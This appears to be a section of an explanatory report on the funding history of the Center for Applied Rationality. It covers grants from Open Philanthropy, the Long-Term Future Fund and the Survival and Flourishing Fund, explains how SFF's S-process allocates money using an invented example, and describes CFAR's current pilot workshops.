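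A larger problem is that Open Philanthropy surveyed mostly success stories, so it learned little about people who had started towards this work and turned away. This matters for CFAR because respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organisations and writings connected with the rationalist community than for others, though there were exceptions. If some of these influences drove people away completely, those people would not have been in the survey, and the scores could make the influences look better than they were.

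The survey probably missed much of what CFAR achieved with the second of Open Philanthropy's two-year grants. Rose thought most of the effects it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018, and AIRCS, one of CFAR's newer programmes, began only in February 2018.

Open Philanthropy did not adjust the rankings for cost either. Yudkowsky's essays were already online and cost almost nothing per new reader, whereas CFAR needed well over $1 million a year. The survey did not measure how much more good CFAR could do with extra money, which a funder would need to know when deciding whether to renew a grant.

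Respondents answered months after the exit grant, so their answers cannot be why Open Philanthropy left. Rose also said that the published results included no change in grantmaking policy. The survey gave CFAR some of its best outside evidence, because Open Philanthropy had chosen the respondents itself and many had named CFAR without prompting from CFAR's staff. But Open Philanthropy did not resume general support in the years that followed.

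### Continued support for teenagers' programmes

Open Philanthropy kept paying for the SPARC summer camp. The grants database of Open Philanthropy showed seven grants to CFAR as of November 2025:

| Award | General support | Teenagers' programmes |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC, May 2016 | – | $304,000 |
| General support, July 2016 | $1,035,000 | – |
| ESPR, probably between 2016 and 2018 | – | $340,000 |
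| SPARC, 2018 | – | $560,000 |
| General support, January 2018 | $1,000,000 | – |
| Exit grant, February 2020 | $375,000 | – |
| SPARC, 2022 | – | $700,000 |
| Total | $2,410,000 | $1,904,000 |

The ESPR grant has no date in the database copy, but appears between the 2016 general grant and the 2018 SPARC grant. Each SPARC grant covered two years, and average annual support for the camp rose from $152,000 to $280,000 and then $350,000. The last increase came after Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for CFAR's other work.

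This money is not a sign of renewed confidence in CFAR. CFAR said that SPARC and ESPR had their own funding and management, and it left them out when it reported its finances. Open Philanthropy made the first SPARC grant largely because it thought highly of several instructors. Most of the people running the camp were volunteers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, both then doctoral students in computer science or AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to free their time by paying for someone to handle logistics. Its main reservation was that CFAR would manage that person.

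### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It did not name them in the announcement. It said it wanted to concentrate on a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had time to engage with.

Oliver Habryka, who had led the LTFF's work on CFAR in 2019, argued that the withdrawal went further than this suggested. He believed that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund organisations associated with certain ideas or groups, however good their other work was. He listed CFAR among them, along with SPARC, MIRI, Lightcone (his own organisation) and the organisers of ESPR. Habryka knew many of the people involved, but Open Philanthropy had already cut much of Lightcone's funding, and he described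 parts of his account as speculation. He did not cite a rejected application from CFAR.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that he had encountered a growing number of misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists about what the organization's global catastrophic risks team funded and why.

Whatever happened in 2024 cannot explain the end of CFAR's general support, which Open Philanthropy had decided on more than four years earlier. It may be more relevant to SPARC, whose last known grant was due to run out around the time of the announcement.

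In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures had become more flexible and was now open to funding work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run strategy. The update did not mention rationality training. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's database showed no grant to CFAR after the one for SPARC in 2022. It is unclear whether the organisation has made one since then under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

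## The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Seven months after Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CFAR, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave CFAR another $174,021. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated both of Open Philanthropy's general grants up to then, also decided how the LTFF spent its money.

*July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) suggested that CFAR and the other recipients use the grants to save their employees' time, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics. Beckstead thought a shortage of money limited their work much less than it once had. He set the amounts roughly by the number of staff at each organisation, and referred readers to what Open Philanthropy had published for his opinion of each one. The grants relied on the same judgement Open Philanthropy had already acted on, although the money came from different donors.

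### Habryka's case in April 2019

By the following spring, a team ran the LTFF and recommended an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the round totaled $875,150, after an unexpected gift of about $715,000. CFAR's grant was the largest, more than twice the size of the next. Oliver Habryka wrote the most detailed public assessment of CFAR by a funder since Open Philanthropy's in 2016.

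Habryka thought the introductory workshops had done a lot of good. They had, he thought, helped people on the edges of the EA and rationality communities form strong ties with those working on existential risk, and made some participants, many of them already in the field, much better at their work. But he cared most about the norms of reasoning that CFAR had helped to establish in these communities. His example was "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a belief on which both of their positions depend. The practice had spread through both communities, and he believed it had improved how people there judged ideas and chose which projects to support.

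Habryka thought most of the value of the two communities might have come from such norms, much as science depends on agreement about what counts as evidence. The early arguments for AI risk were hard to test by experiment. He thought they were logically and philosophically sound and consistent with good models of technological progress and game theory, but could gain support only among people with the habits of thought needed to assess them.

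This case does not depend on how many people CFAR recruited. If CFAR improved how a whole community argues, people who never attended a workshop benefit too, and an alumni survey would miss most of the effect. The case is also much harder to check, because a funder would have to know how hundreds of people would have reasoned without CFAR. Someone who doubts the arguments for AI risk could describe the same effect as a fault. The donor who objected to CFAR's new focus in 2016 feared roughly this, and Habryka's argument does little to answer that fear because it assumes the community's conclusions were sound.

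### His doubts, and why he acted anyway

Habryka was unsure whether CFAR could keep doing this much good. Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and other early staff had left, and he expected organisations to get a lot worse when that happens. He also thought Anna Salamon had become less involved, though talking to her made him unsure of this. CFAR seemed to him to be struggling to attract very able people. A former instructor who applied to the LTFF in the same round believed most of the people who had left CFAR had burned out.

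The remaining staff did not want to run more introductory workshops and, as far as Habryka could tell, did not find them very exciting. He thought these workshops were one of CFAR's best ways to have a large effect.

Habryka thought CFAR's newer staff cared less about truth-seeking than the original staff had. He wrote that the classes had always focused on personal productivity and achieving goals, and that participants learned to care about what is true from the original staff, through small conversations and the general culture. If he was right, CFAR could keep teaching the same classes and still lose the benefit he valued most.

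Habryka recommended the grant partly because CFAR urgently needed money. It had skipped its fundraiser the previous autumn after making serious mistakes with a panel it had set up to handle community disputes. CFAR thought it would be wrong to ask the community for donations before it had investigated them and published a statement, and Habryka agreed. He thought that without a grant, CFAR might have to lay off many of its staff or take some other irreversible step. The $150,000 was meant to prevent that until the next grant round, when he hoped to have a firmer opinion.

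He was also enthusiastic about the AIRCS workshops for programmers, but gave them less weight because he expected MIRI to pay for them anyway. In the same round he recommended only $50,000 for MIRI because it already had enough money, although he admired it and trusted its decisions. The sizes of the two grants reflect how much money each organisation had more than which one he thought was better.

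Habryka disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee. He ran LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR but raised its own money and hired its own staff. He said he felt free to criticise CFAR, though working one floor away made him slightly more hesitant to be harsh about individuals.

### A second recommendation that the fund never paid

In August 2019 the LTFF recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, but its managers withdrew the recommendation because a private donor had offered to pay this sum instead (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

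In its application to the LTFF, CFAR called recruitment the "most legible" form of its impact and "probably its most important", and noted that 27% of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI had attended a CFAR workshop. It also gave the LTFF a confidential list of graduates who had later decided to work on AI safety, with its own estimates of how much it had influenced each decision. The published summary gives a total of 24 people, 16 of them at MIRI.

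Habryka was satisfied with CFAR's recruitment record, but most of his assessment was about how hard CFAR was to judge. He contrasted it with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. A donor can predict what that charity will do next year and later check whether it did. CFAR's staff did whatever they judged best, so a donor had to decide whether to trust them. Habryka saw some advantage in this, because organisations that pursue a simple measure tend to improve on it while getting worse at their purpose. He still thought CFAR should make its work easier for outsiders to understand.

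He did trust CFAR's decisions, mainly because he had learned a lot from Salamon and had made some of his most important strategic choices at CFAR events. He now expected Salamon to keep making many of CFAR's plans, which eased one of his worries from April. He admitted that this evidence would probably not persuade other people. Such personal trust could not have met the test Open Philanthropy set in 2018.

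The LTFF therefore gave CFAR $324,021 over two rounds. The table of contents in Habryka (2019), published in November, lists 13 of the next round's 15 grants, and none of them is for CFAR. No later LTFF grant to CFAR is known.

### How the S-process arrives at an amount

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the amounts of its grants but not its reasons. The amounts come out of the S-process, and the way it works limits what one can infer from them. The S stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A round goes roughly like this:

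1. Organisations apply, and the assessors, whom SFF calls recommenders, study the applications.
2. For each applicant, an assessor estimates the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The assessors discuss the applicants and revise their estimates.
4. Each funder makes similar estimates for the assessors, to set how much money to entrust to each of them.
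5. A program simulates the assessors spending this money in turn. Each gives the next small sum to whichever applicant they think would use it best, taking into account what the applicant has already received.
6. The funders make any final changes and decide what to give.

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide between a workshop organisation and a research group, and take turns giving $100,000 at a time (all the figures are invented). The table shows how much good each assessor thinks a dollar would do, on a scale of 0 to 10.

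| | Workshops, Ana | Workshops, Ben | Research, Ana | Research, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Third $100,000 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Ana gives her first $100,000 to the workshops and Ben gives his to the research group. On her second turn, Ana still scores the workshops slightly higher (6 against 5), so she gives them another $100,000, and Ben again funds the research group. Each organisation ends up with $200,000. If Ana and Ben had averaged their scores and funded the best options, the workshops would have received only $100,000. The S-process rewards an applicant that one assessor likes very much, even if the others do not.

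If someone who agrees with Ben replaces Ana in the next round, the workshops get nothing, even though they are just as good as before.

### SFF's grants to CFAR

The table combines the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations with the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The total for the third quarter of 2019 is the sum of the listed grants. The table omits rounds with no money for CFAR, or for LessWrong or Lightcone through CFAR.

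| Round | For CFAR's own work | Through CFAR to LessWrong or Lightcone | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $110,000 | $260,000 | $0.88 million |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $150,000 | – | $2.01 million |
| 2020, first half | – | $430,000 | $1.82 million |
| 2020, second half | $254,000 | – | $3.63 million |
| 2021, first half | $1,207,000 | $1,055,000 | $9.76 million |
| 2021, second half | – | $880,000 | $9.61 million |
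| 2022, second half | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | – | $1,733,000 | $21 million |
| 2023, second half | – | $410,000 | $21.29 million |
| 2024, outside the S-process | – | $1,920,000 | – |
| 2026 | $5,000 | – | $63.64 million |
| Total | $2,176,000 | $7,688,000 | |

SFF's support for CFAR's own work nearly equals the $2,410,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in general support. More than half of it came in a single grant in the first half of 2021, the largest of that round. Open Philanthropy had ended its support a year earlier with a grant meant to last about a year, so SFF's money arrived at about the time CFAR would have needed to replace it. That may be why the grant was so large, but SFF did not say so. CFAR had also stopped its workshops because of the pandemic, so the assessors cannot simply have been paying for it to continue its earlier work.

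Critch helped found CFAR, SFF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, through which SFF received its starting money. These ties could suggest favouritism in 2021, but they were still there in later rounds, when CFAR got little or nothing. Some assessors have publicly described how the rounds work, but none is known to have explained the decisions about CFAR.

The middle column of the table shows money for other organisations. LessWrong, and later Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs it, received donations through CFAR because CFAR had the legal status to accept them. SFF also sent about $414,000 through CFAR to smaller projects, including rationality meetups and work on AI hardware. Grants that name CFAR as the receiving charity total about $10.3 million, nearly five times what SFF recommended for CFAR itself. Counting them all as support for CFAR would also make that support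 appear to have stayed high until 2024, although CFAR's own grants stopped after 2022.

### The missing $150,000 and the $5,000

CFAR reports that it received $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025, but SFF's list of grants for that year doesn't include one to CFAR. The money may have been a speculation grant, which SFF makes faster and outside its main rounds. About 20 people each have a budget for these grants, and the budget grows or shrinks depending on how the S-process later values their choices. Critch and Habryka designed the system, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that individuals choose these grants and that they may not match the fund's long-term aims. If the $150,000 was a speculation grant, it shows that at least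 one grantor thought CFAR was worth funding, but it says little about the views of SFF as a whole.

CFAR's absence from the main 2025 list is also hard to interpret, because it is not known whether CFAR applied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Nate Soares of MIRI as one of the twelve assessors. He had praised CFAR's effect on MIRI's staff and might have been expected to favour it, but it is not known whether he was free to assess CFAR if it did apply.

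In 2026 CFAR did receive a grant, of $5,000 from Jaan Tallinn. The round distributed more than twice its highest advance estimate, so a shortage of money cannot explain the small sum. The S-process would produce such a grant if at least one assessor thought CFAR's first few thousand dollars worth giving and none thought the same of the next few thousand. This is not necessarily a poor result for CFAR, because an assessor might have rated further money low if CFAR had asked for little or had other funders.

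When SFF opened its 2026 round, it guaranteed an evaluation only to applicants that had first received a speculation grant. CFAR may therefore have received more from SFF that year than the $5,000 in the list.

### MATS, Lightcone and Moskovitz's money

SFF kept paying to train AI safety researchers after its grants to CFAR stopped. It supported MATS, a programme in which aspiring researchers work on a project under an experienced mentor, with $442,000 in the second half of 2023 (including $97,000 for its London branch), $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025. CFAR received nothing for its own work in any of those rounds.

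The comparison makes it unlikely that SFF's assessors had lost interest in talent pipelines altogether. MATS also appeals to funders who want researchers because its participants produce research during the programme that an assessor can read, whereas CFAR participants leave with a list of personal problems and some techniques for solving them.

However, SFF's list does not show that any assessor compared CFAR with MATS and preferred MATS. The two may not have applied in the same rounds, and they had different budgets and other sources of money. SFF's grants to MATS also fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, and none is listed for 2026. A drop in SFF funding alone does not prove that either organization failed.

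In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. His largest listed grant, $3,011,000, went to Lightcone, and none is listed for CFAR. Habryka had believed that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund either organisation after 2024, but Moskovitz was now funding Lightcone through SFF. A general refusal to fund organisations close to the rationalist community therefore cannot be the whole reason CFAR got nothing from him in this round.

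Moskovitz or the assessors may have had a specific objection to CFAR. They may equally have thought that Lightcone, which runs websites used by thousands of people, could do more with a large sum than an organisation holding a workshop or two a year.

### What CFAR now asks donors to support

CFAR now works on a much smaller scale. Besides the $150,000 from SFF, CFAR lists $166,000 from a private donor in the third quarter of 2025. Its income in 2019 was several times as large. It missed its latest fundraising goal, but donations helped pay for a workshop in January 2026 and preparations for another in September. CFAR says it spent all the donations on staff working on the new workshops. It also rents out its venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, to other groups.

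It describes the workshops as pilots for a new approach to rationality. About eight people develop the curriculum. Every week they test material on one or two volunteers at a time, looking for reactions that their theories of how people think would not have predicted. They discuss the results at a fortnightly colloquium and sometimes hold three-day retreats to prepare. At the workshops, CFAR wants to see what happens when a whole group practises the techniques together, since people think differently in company. CFAR promises to publish what it learns on LessWrong so that others can criticise it and build on it.

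In 2019, CFAR told the LTFF that recruitment was probably its most important effect. In its current appeal to donors, CFAR sets no goal for recruiting people into AI safety. Donors are now funding an experiment, which CFAR acknowledges may fail because the workshops may involve more difficult dynamics than it has realised.
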